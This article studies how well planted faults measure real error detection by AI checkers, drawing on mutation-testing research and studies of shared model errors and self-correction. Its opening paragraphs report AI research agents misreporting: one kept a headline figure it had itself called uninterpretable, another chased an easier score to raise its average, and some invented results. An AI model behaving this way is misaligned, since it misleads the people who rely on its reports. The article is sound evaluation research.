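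In one run, an agent compared how well a simple model and a neural network predicted the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the data, while the agent expected more than 60 percent. The agent's review called the main finding "uninterpretable". The agent could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a basic forecast, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent figure.

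Another agent was scored on its average over six problems and correctly identified the one that most needed work, which had a score of −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve that score, the agent spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the published result, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. Improving the worst score by less than 4 percent would have raised the average just as much.

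The 82.5 percent is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent found no serious flaw, so the share that left a flaw uncorrected must be at least as high among runs where the agent found one. If these labels are right, an agent's ability to find flaws poorly predicts whether it will correct its conclusions.

The exact figure is uncertain because an AI judge labelled the runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85 percent of the failures the judge reported were correct, and it found about 81 percent of those the experts had marked. These are averages over 45 kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for this one. They treat the group it belongs to as less certain than the rest. The judge also had to decide when a flaw was serious enough to require a new conclusion, since human researchers often publish results with a list of limitations. Some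 agents may also have found the flaw too late to fix it within their limits on time and text, though they could still have weakened the claim in the abstract.

The rate of invented results varied much more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Leaving a known flaw uncorrected was among the ten most common failures for seven of the eight systems, so a model that rarely invents results may still fail to correct flaws it has identified.

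Fei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having software outside the model refuse a report until the agent corrects either the result or the claim. Zhou's astrophysics pipeline, tested earlier with planted defects, has a related rule that rejects any number in a report without an approved source. Its instructions also tell the agents that they lose nothing by reporting a failure. Four of its six runs did not recover all 14 published measurements, and their reports listed the missing ones as not measured. In one of those four, an agent had calculated two of the missing values with unapproved code, but the final report left them out. Six runs without a comparison group can't show whether the rule, the instructions or the choice of models was responsible.

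## Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

The Mills estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. Software engineers have tested this assumption for decades by comparing planted errors with natural ones from old bug reports. The evidence for AI agents is recent and much more limited.

### How far apart the two rates can be

Let d(x) be the chance that a checker catches fault x. The test measures the average of d over the planted faults, while the user wants the average over the natural ones. If fault x makes up a share p(x) of the planted faults and q(x) of the natural ones, the two averages differ by

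Σ [p(x) − q(x)] d(x).

Suppose a tester plants three kinds of fault in a laboratory's balance code and asks two reviewers to find them. The tester cannot see how well the reviewers find natural faults.

| Kind of fault | Share of planted faults | Share of natural faults | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 60% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Indexing error | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
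| Unsuitable method | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Average over planted faults | | | 77% | 68% |
| Average over natural faults | | | 49% | 60% |

Both reviewers do worse on the natural faults, because half of these are unsuitable methods, such as the rule that dropped readings far from 100 grams. Reviewer A leads the other by 9 percentage points on the planted faults but trails by 11 on the natural ones.

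The total-variation distance measures how different two mixes are. It is half the sum of the differences between their shares, ignoring signs. Here it is (40 + 0 + 40)/2 = 40 percent, which is also the share of planted faults the tester would have to replace to match the natural mix. The two detection rates can't differ by more than this distance. They differ by exactly this much if the checker catches every fault of the kinds that are too common in the test and none of the kinds that are too rare. So if A catches 77 percent of planted faults, it must catch at least 37 percent of natural ones.

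If the two mixes have no kind of fault in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A checker could then catch every planted fault and no natural one. It could also do equally well on both, so a distance of 1 doesn't prove that the test is misleading.

The bound applies to individual faults, but testers usually compare broad kinds. If every planted constant is wrong by 10 percent and every natural one by 0.1 percent, the two sets of wrong constants don't overlap and the true distance is 60 percent, but the table still gives 40 percent. Sorting faults into broad kinds can't increase the distance, so a distance between kinds is only a minimum. A tester who knows the natural mix can reweight the results for each kind and get A's 49 percent directly, but only if planted and natural faults of the same kind are equally easy to find.

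### Killing mutants

The most studied planted faults come from mutation testing, which software engineers use to judge a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different operator or a deleted line. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

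*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the subject, uses as its example a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, giving a if a < b and b otherwise. Two possible tests call the function with 1 and 2, one in each order, and check that it returns 1.

| Change to the function | Test with a = 1, b = 2 | Test with a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a < b with a > b | Returns 2, killed | Returns 2, killed |
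| Delete the comparison and always return b | Returns 2, killed | Returns 1, survives |
| Replace a < b with a ≤ b | Returns 1, survives | Returns 1, survives |

The first test kills two of the three mutants and the second kills one, so the first is better. No test can kill the last mutant, which software engineers call an equivalent mutant, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then either answer is right. Leaving such mutants in the total makes the tests look worse than they are, but no program can recognise all of them. The AI-written paper errors had the same problem when an edit left the sentence vaguer but still true.

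Two hypotheses connect mutants to real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes are small departures from the right program, much like mutants. If so, the mix of planted faults is close to the natural mix. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. If so, planted faults can still be useful when their mix differs from the natural one, because tests that catch them will also catch real faults.

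### Mutants and real bugs

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real faults with planted ones, called mutants, in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. The program came with 38 real faults that people had corrected during testing and use. From a pool of 13,585 tests, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the real faults and on a tenth of the mutants. The median detection rate was 76 percent for real faults and 75 percent for mutants.

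Andrews and colleagues got a very different result for seven smaller programs in which experienced programmers had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. On average, the test suites caught 22 percentage points more of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults. The people who prepared those programs had discarded about 38 percent of the suggested faults as too easy to detect and 18 percent as too hard. Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-planted faults make tests look worse than they are, the opposite of Musa's objection that planted defects are too easy. *DiscoveryAgent* selected its 36 planted errors in a similar way, so the finding that people caught a tenth of them with the audit agent's help applies to a filtered set.

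One program with real faults is a narrow basis for a general claim. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code, and made 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the program's versions just before and just after the repair, and removed any unrelated changes. If the test that the developers had added to expose the fault killed mutants that the earlier tests had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to those mutants.

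By this measure, 73 percent of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Of the 95 that were not, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and Just and colleagues saw no obvious mutation that could imitate the other 63. In 37 of those 63 cases, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, a plausible mistake that changing a single operator in a correct algorithm cannot reproduce.

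Part of the coupling came from added tests reaching new code. Tests that ran lines no earlier test had run killed an average of 28 additional mutants. The other added tests killed an average of 2, and 40 percent of them killed none.

Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more of the real faults, and the correlation was moderate or strong for most of the programs.

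### Why the studies disagree

A suite of 1,000 tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more real faults than a suite of 10. The two numbers would rise together even if mutants had nothing else in common with real faults. Just and colleagues controlled for how much code the tests ran, but not for the number of tests.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes, and most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they drew suites of equal size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20, which shows that most of the apparent link came from suite size.

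This is consistent with the result for Space, where all the suites had 100 tests, because Andrews and colleagues compared average detection rates, while Papadakis and colleagues asked whether suites that kill more mutants also catch more faults. A class can have the same average mark in two subjects even if different pupils come top in each. The objection about size also applies less to the 73 percent coupling result, because the suites in each pair differed by one new or modified test. Just and colleagues found no significant difference between added and modified tests in how often the mutation score rose.

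Mutation scores were still useful at the top of the range. Papadakis and colleagues compared the highest-scoring tenth of test suites with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly better at detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults, with average improvements of 11 and 46 percent. So writing tests to kill more mutants is a reasonable way to improve a suite, even though a small difference in score between two suites means little.

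Papadakis and colleagues also found that at least half of the real faults had a very close match among the mutants, meaning a mutant that nearly the same tests detected. But these matches made up less than 1 percent of all mutants, and the rest mostly added noise to the score. Testers might get a better estimate from a few planted faults that behave like real ones than from thousands of arbitrary changes, but it is hard to know beforehand which faults will behave that way.

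### Mutants in scientific code

Just's five programs included a mathematics library, the closest of them to scientific software. It had the highest share of uncoupled faults, 38 of 106, or 36 percent. For 30 of those 38, no obvious mutation would imitate the fault.

Some of the numerical faults would be familiar to scientists. In one, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. A computer can return zero for the product of two nonzero numbers when the true product doesn't fit in the space available, so the check sometimes reported a zero when there was none. In another, the program divided two whole numbers and lost the fractional part of the result.

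Deciding when a test has killed a mutant is also harder in numerical code, because a small difference in output may be ordinary rounding. Suppose a mutant of the balance code divides by 5 instead of 4 when calculating the standard deviation of the five readings. The average stays at 100.0 grams, but the stated uncertainty falls from 0.35 to 0.32. A test that checks only the average can't kill this mutant. A test that checks the uncertainty kills it with a tolerance of 5 percent but not with one of 20 percent. The mutation score therefore depends on the tolerance as well as on which cases the tests cover.

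*Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) notes that Hook and Kelly had earlier used mutation on scientific software with this difficulty in mind. The 2026 study plants a narrower class of changes, altering experimental choices that could influence a machine-learning result, and checks whether a fixed validation workflow prevents them. For instance, splitting the data differently between training and testing can change a published score while every ordinary test of the code still passes. Choosing mutations this way makes them more relevant to one kind of research error, but a workflow that blocks all of them could still miss a wrong formula.

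### Real incidents in data pipelines

The conference paper *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) makes a similar comparison for AI agents that investigate faults in databases. In one example, a company's daily revenue appears as $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The agent has to trace the figure back through several tables and find that one of them supplies the previous day's exchange rates.

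The researchers planted each fault by changing a working pipeline, then ran it again and recorded the symptom. They also collected real incidents from public code repositories, keeping those whose symptom appeared before the repair and disappeared after it. The table shows how often each model named the right cause in two separate comparisons.

| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
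| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Second comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

In the first comparison, the distance between the kinds of planted and real faults was 1.0. Nearly all of the real incidents were queries that ran properly but didn't calculate what the analyst had asked for. The planted faults were mostly structural, such as duplicate records or tables joined on the wrong column. The bound therefore allowed a difference of any size between the two detection rates.

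The order of the models was nevertheless the same for planted and real faults in both comparisons. This is limited evidence, because three models would be in the same order by chance one time in six, and the first comparison used only 10 real incidents, which each model investigated twice. In the second, DeepSeek solved 2 of 40 real incidents and Gemini none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second comparison does show that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of the other two on real incidents as well.

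Absolute success rates on planted faults did not match those on these incidents. DeepSeek's score on planted faults would have predicted about 16 correct answers out of 40, but it got 2. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on planted faults was 29 percentage points lower than its score on the incidents, so no single correction factor would fix both predictions.

Kwok and colleagues also give results for each kind of planted fault, which show that an agent's average score can depend heavily on how many of each kind the tester plants. They counted a diagnosis only if the agent named the right cause and had inspected at least half of the relevant evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed between 96 and 100 percent of the duplicate records, wrong joins, date errors and missing uniqueness rules, but only 15 percent of the missing-value faults and 8 percent of the renamed columns.

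### When a ranking carries over

If one checker is better than another at every kind of fault, it will stay ahead whatever the mix of faults. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.5 Flash on every kind of planted fault except renamed columns. A ranking of models that differ greatly in ability is therefore fairly reliable.

The ranking of close competitors depends on the mix of planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code tied on the planted astrophysics errors with the long prompt. More numerical errors would have put Claude Code ahead, and more mathematical ones would have favoured GPT-5.5. Anyone choosing between the two would do better to compare their results on the kinds of error that matter for their work.

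Software studies also show that absolute detection rates sometimes carry over from planted faults to real ones, and that rankings sometimes don't. In the program Space, the average detection rates for mutants and real faults were almost equal. In the programs that Papadakis and colleagues studied, mutation scores were poor at ranking test suites of equal size.

### Faults written by language models

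Testers increasingly ask language models to write the errors they plant, partly in the hope of making them more realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared this approach with a rule-based tool, ProFIPy, on OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud data centres. ProFIPy makes fixed kinds of change, such as leaving out a function call. For the language-model approach, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,007 real bugs that had escaped testing in Python projects, and asked each model to put one realistic fault into a function.

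They made 122 faulty versions of the software and ran the same operations on each, including starting a virtual machine, attaching a disk and writing to it. All three methods had produced a usable fault in the same 37 functions, 20 of them in Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines.

| Result | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures, 37 shared functions | 19 | 18 | 22 |
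| Crashes at start-up, 20 shared Nova functions | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Silent failures, same 20 functions | 7 | 2 | 4 |

In a silent failure, the software reports success but leaves something unusable, such as a disk that nobody can write to. The researchers could detect these only by checking the result independently.

The three methods produced failures about equally often, but the kinds of failure differed. A monitor that detected only crashes would have caught 1 of ProFIPy's faults in the shared Nova functions and 6 of DeepSeek's. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the models tend to rewrite larger parts of a function, which is more likely to stop a service at once. The rule-based changes are smaller, so the software keeps running and passes bad results to other components. Some of the difference could be due to chance because the counts are small.

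Training on real bugs didn't make the models' faults representative. The training examples had all escaped testing, but a fault that stops a service from starting would seldom escape it. The study didn't compare either method with natural faults in OpenStack, so it can't show which is closer to them. Silent failures are more useful to plant in a test of scientific pipelines, though, because a scientist will notice a crash without a checker.

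### Tests made of natural errors

A tester can avoid this problem by collecting natural errors instead of planting them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors, and ran ten language models on each paper eight times. The scores are now mostly outdated. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the best original detection rate was 21.1 percent. A year later, a single call to a language model found more than half of the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers.

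The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The newer test left out duplicated figures and other image errors, which dominate SPOT and may be harder for a model to find. With only 29 errors, a detection rate near one half is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The errors were also already public, so a newer model may have learned about some of them in training.

A collection of natural errors is also limited to errors that somebody found. Suppose a field's papers contain 100 errors, and people have discovered the 40 easiest. An AI reviewer catches 36 of those and 12 of the other 60. Its detection rate is 90 percent on the known errors but 48 percent on all 100. The studies of mutants have this limit too. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 possible bug fixes and kept 357, partly because they needed a test that exposed each fault. Planted errors don't have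 to be discovered first, so a tester can include kinds that people rarely notice.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* where the filter was the AI checker itself. Their system, BenchGuard, uses language models to look for defects in benchmarks for AI agents. They ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine experts had already reviewed. It found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one, the instructions called for a heart recording with 1,000 measurements per second, but the reference solution used a different file with 100.

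Tu and colleagues then counted how many of the 12 defects each of five models could find by itself, without seeing any agent's attempt at the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 and the others found 7 each. The 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, so a defect that no model could find would not be on the list, and these counts are not detection rates in the usual sense. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 12 a set of confirmed discoveries.

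The list for BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, was more independent. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17 of them, which gave 24 separate issues. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of these, or 54 percent, compared with 83 percent of the defects in ScienceAgentBench. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the source of the list may explain only part of the drop. The five models together identified 20 of the 24 issues, but they made 383 objections to the 50 tasks, and someone had to sort through the objections that didn't match those issues.

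The experts' list wasn't complete either. One reference solution silently removed two samples from the data, although the instructions never mentioned this. All five models objected to the removal, but the experts had not listed it.

Planted and natural errors have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of flawed answers to difficult questions. Some datasets use answers that already contained flaws. For others, models introduced the flaws, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. The datasets cover different subjects, from medicine to coding, so a difference in detection between them could come from the subject rather than from how the flaws arose. A cleaner comparison would use planted and natural errors in papers or code from the same field and give them to the same checkers. Even 40 natural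 errors would be enough to expose a checker that finds 90 percent of planted errors but only half of the natural ones.

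## What if the planted fault is one the agent would make itself?

Copying an agent's own errors gives the closest match between planted and natural faults. But an agent usually makes an error because its underlying model treats the wrong step as correct, and a checker built on the same model may well do the same. The checker may catch more faults that are unfamiliar to the agent, but that detection rate may not apply to the agent's own errors. The total-variation bound allows a large gap between the two detection rates when the mixes of planted and natural faults differ, and the DataTrace models had gaps in both directions.

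Suppose an agent errs in 10 percent of its analyses. If a review catches 95 percent of those errors, 0.5 percent of all analyses still contain one. If the review catches 95 percent of planted faults but only 40 percent of the agent's own errors, 6 percent of all analyses still contain an error, twelve times as many.

Hard-to-catch errors make up most of the errors left after review, even when they are only some of the errors the agent makes. If 10 percent of analyses contain an error before review, and the review catches 95 percent of one half of these errors and 40 percent of the other half, 3.25 percent of analyses still contain an error. Raising the 95 percent catch rate to 100 percent would only reduce this to 3 percent.

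### Missed, or written anyway?

A planted fault's survival is hard to interpret when the agent would make the same choice by default. One mutant of the balance code divided by 5 instead of 4 when calculating the standard deviation of five readings. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, also divides by the number of readings by default, so an agent could easily write this fault unprompted.

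Suppose the tester gives an agent the faulty code in 100 runs and lets it change anything, and the final code contains the fault in 60 of them. The agent may have left the planted step alone in all 60, or it may have replaced the step with its own version and made the same mistake.

A control arm with nothing planted can separate the two. The tester leaves the step blank, so that the agent has to write it, and counts how often the fault appears. Let t be the share of runs that end with the fault when the tester planted it, c the share in the control arm, and r the share of planted runs in which the agent replaced the step with its own version. If the agent makes the mistake equally often in both arms when it writes the step itself, then t = (1 − r) + rc, so

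r = (1 − t)/(1 − c).

| Fault in final code, planted arm | Fault in final code, control arm | Runs in which the agent replaced the step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 57% |
| 60% | 58% | 95% |
| 96% | 95% | 80%, but very uncertain |
| 100% | 100% | Unknown |

In the first row, the agent left the planted step alone in all 60 runs where the fault survived. In the third row, the agent left the step alone in only 5 runs and wrote the same fault itself in the other 55. The first agent needs to read the code it receives, while the agent in the third row needs to learn the right divisor.

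The method fails when the agent nearly always writes the fault. With 100 runs in each arm, the 80 percent in the fourth row comes from 4 runs without the fault in the planted arm and 5 in the other. If the planted arm had 2 such runs instead of 4, the figure would drop to 40 percent. In the last row, more runs wouldn't help, because an agent that ignores the step and one that always rewrites it produce the same result.

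A third arm that already has the correct divisor, 4, can help in that case. If the agent changes the 4 to a 5, it is rewriting the step and prefers the wrong version. If it leaves the 4 alone, it either didn't check the step or had no strong preference.

The formula also assumes that the planted code doesn't influence what the agent writes. An agent that has just read the wrong version may be more likely to repeat it, in which case the formula underestimates r. A log of the agent's edits would be more direct evidence, though an agent can replace a faulty step out of habit without noticing the fault.

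### The same error, attributed to someone else

A model can also miss an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (success rate after its own error) / (success rate after the user's error),

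where success means reaching the right final answer. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65 percent.

The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to real mistakes in AI-written solutions to maths problems. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data, which rarely included examples of self-correction. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many with self-corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

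Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or even did slightly better with their own errors. That suggests the problem is largely out of date, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user message or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often some of the models explicitly rejected the claim in 30 arithmetic problems.

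| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 53% | 50% | 83% |

The gains for gpt-oss-20B were not statistically significant. Qwen3-30B gained 30 percentage points when the claim was in memory, but nothing when it came from the user. Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the new label may not explain the whole improvement. Both reasoning models are small, and neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

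The result also depends on how the test is scored. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, although the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same behaviour in reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, they gave the right final answer but left the planted error in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected it in less than 6 percent. A right answer with an uncorrected error counts as a success if the tester scores final answers, but as a miss if the tester looks for an objection. In a scientific record, the uncorrected step could still mislead someone who reuses it.

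Models can also be lenient when they grade their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated software fixes from 0 to 10 and scored their own as more correct than identical fixes attributed to other models.

The models in Tsui's main test had not made the errors attributed to them. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, so attributing an error to someone else helps much less when the model really made it. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have found those errors just as convincing coming from someone else.

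### Different models, same mistakes

A second model can only catch errors that it doesn't share with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

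This also affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

More recent models share mistakes as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gives examples closer to data analysis. In one task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the total for the whole company. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both recorded a wrong cost variance taken from the same source.

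Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
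| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

The correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. In this example, changing the family removes less than a third of the gap between correlated and independent errors. Using a second model from the same family that accepts half as many false claims helps slightly more than changing the family.

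The real results were similar. With that method, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With another method, this joint rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so someone choosing a second model should measure the pair's joint rate instead of relying on the company names. The 15 models judged the same claims separately, and their errors might be more correlated if one model had to review another's work.

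Adding more models soon stops helping much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the design effect used for repeated planted faults, the nine models count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. An unlimited number of such models would count as only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

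In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models gave a wrong answer to the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 percent), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. A few of the 17 might have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

Wide knowledge can itself cause a model to miss a fault. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed essential parts of definitions and asked models whether the definitions were correct. One definition of a standby component left out that it takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 restated the definition in its reasoning with the missing part included, then accepted the incomplete version. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same kind of mistake with another definition. A checker could likewise overlook the absence of an obvious step in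 an analysis by assuming that the agent had done it.

### Harvesting the agent's own errors

One way to make a test more realistic is to study the errors an agent makes and plant similar ones, but these may still differ too much from the agent's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) show why in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach three small language models to correct themselves in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. A fifth of the training examples contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

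The planted errors for multiplication were very close to the natural ones, which copies of the same models made after training only on correct examples. For each of 100 natural errors per model, the team generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in the calculation. At least 95 percent of the natural errors exactly matched one of these planted errors. Yet the models recognised far fewer natural errors than planted ones.

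| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors but 99 percent of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake. The training improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication and by about 10 points in sudoku for two of the three models.

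A likely reason is that the same wrong number is easier to recognise in some calculations than in others. Planted errors could appear at any step, including many the model would have done correctly, whereas natural errors appear only at steps where the model goes wrong, and it may go wrong there again when it checks. The study trained very small models, so its detection rates don't apply to current agents. But it shows that a tester can match the content of natural errors almost perfectly and still greatly overestimate the detection rate.

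Collecting the agent's own errors, along with the work that led to them, would be safer. The tester runs the agent on tasks with known answers, finds the first wrong step in each failed run and gives the checker the work up to that point. An agent that errs in 10 percent of its analyses needs about 500 runs to produce 50 such errors. The tester also has to find the errors by comparing results with the known answers, because errors that a similar model has already objected to, like many of Zhou's, are likely to be easier to catch than average.

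Harvesting makes the measured detection rate more realistic but doesn't improve the checker. It also has to be repeated when the model changes, because a new model may make different errors.

### A reviewer from another family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and then judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models in other families. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. By this measure, for the agent that errs 10 percent of the time, a review that accepts every correct analysis gains 9.4 percentage points if it also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, and 3.8 points if it accepts 60 percent of them.

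Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. The gains were larger in maths and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as answering the question.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports similar evidence. A panel of models from other families chose among answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and did better than DeepSeek itself on all seven sets of questions. But some of the panel's advantage may come from combining the opinions of several models.

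A model's ability matters as well as its family. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors in solutions to 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote each solution. Then, without running any code, either the same model or the other one reviewed the solution and could replace it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
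|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 could recognize and fix most of its own wrong solutions. Claude fixed a few more, but the pair did slightly worse than Claude alone. When Claude was the writer, the reviewer from another company fixed no more errors than Claude itself and broke many more correct solutions. Ten wrong solutions are too few to compare the reviewers precisely, but the result is a reason not to choose a weaker reviewer just because it is a different model.

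Song's results with the 150 planted errors described earlier are similarly ambiguous. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of the writer, Claude Opus 4.6, together found 85 of the errors (56.7 percent), while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, found fewer errors per review than Claude did.

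The best reviewer also depended on the material. With the same instructions, the fresh Claude session had an F1 score of 0.41 on code, against 0.30 for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 0.41 and Claude 0.25. Some false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge, such as reports that tools associated with Claude didn't exist.

According to Song's logs, Claude also planted the errors. Because it did this deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how well a second model family catches errors that the first makes unintentionally.

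### A fresh session

Starting a new session is easier than adding another model. In the new session, the model sees only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it, so it no longer reads the errors as part of its own earlier answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with the same 150 errors, and Song later revised the results.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Detection rate | Share of objections matching a planted error | F1 |
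|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 0.27 |
| Twice, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 0.22 |
| Once, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 0.29 |

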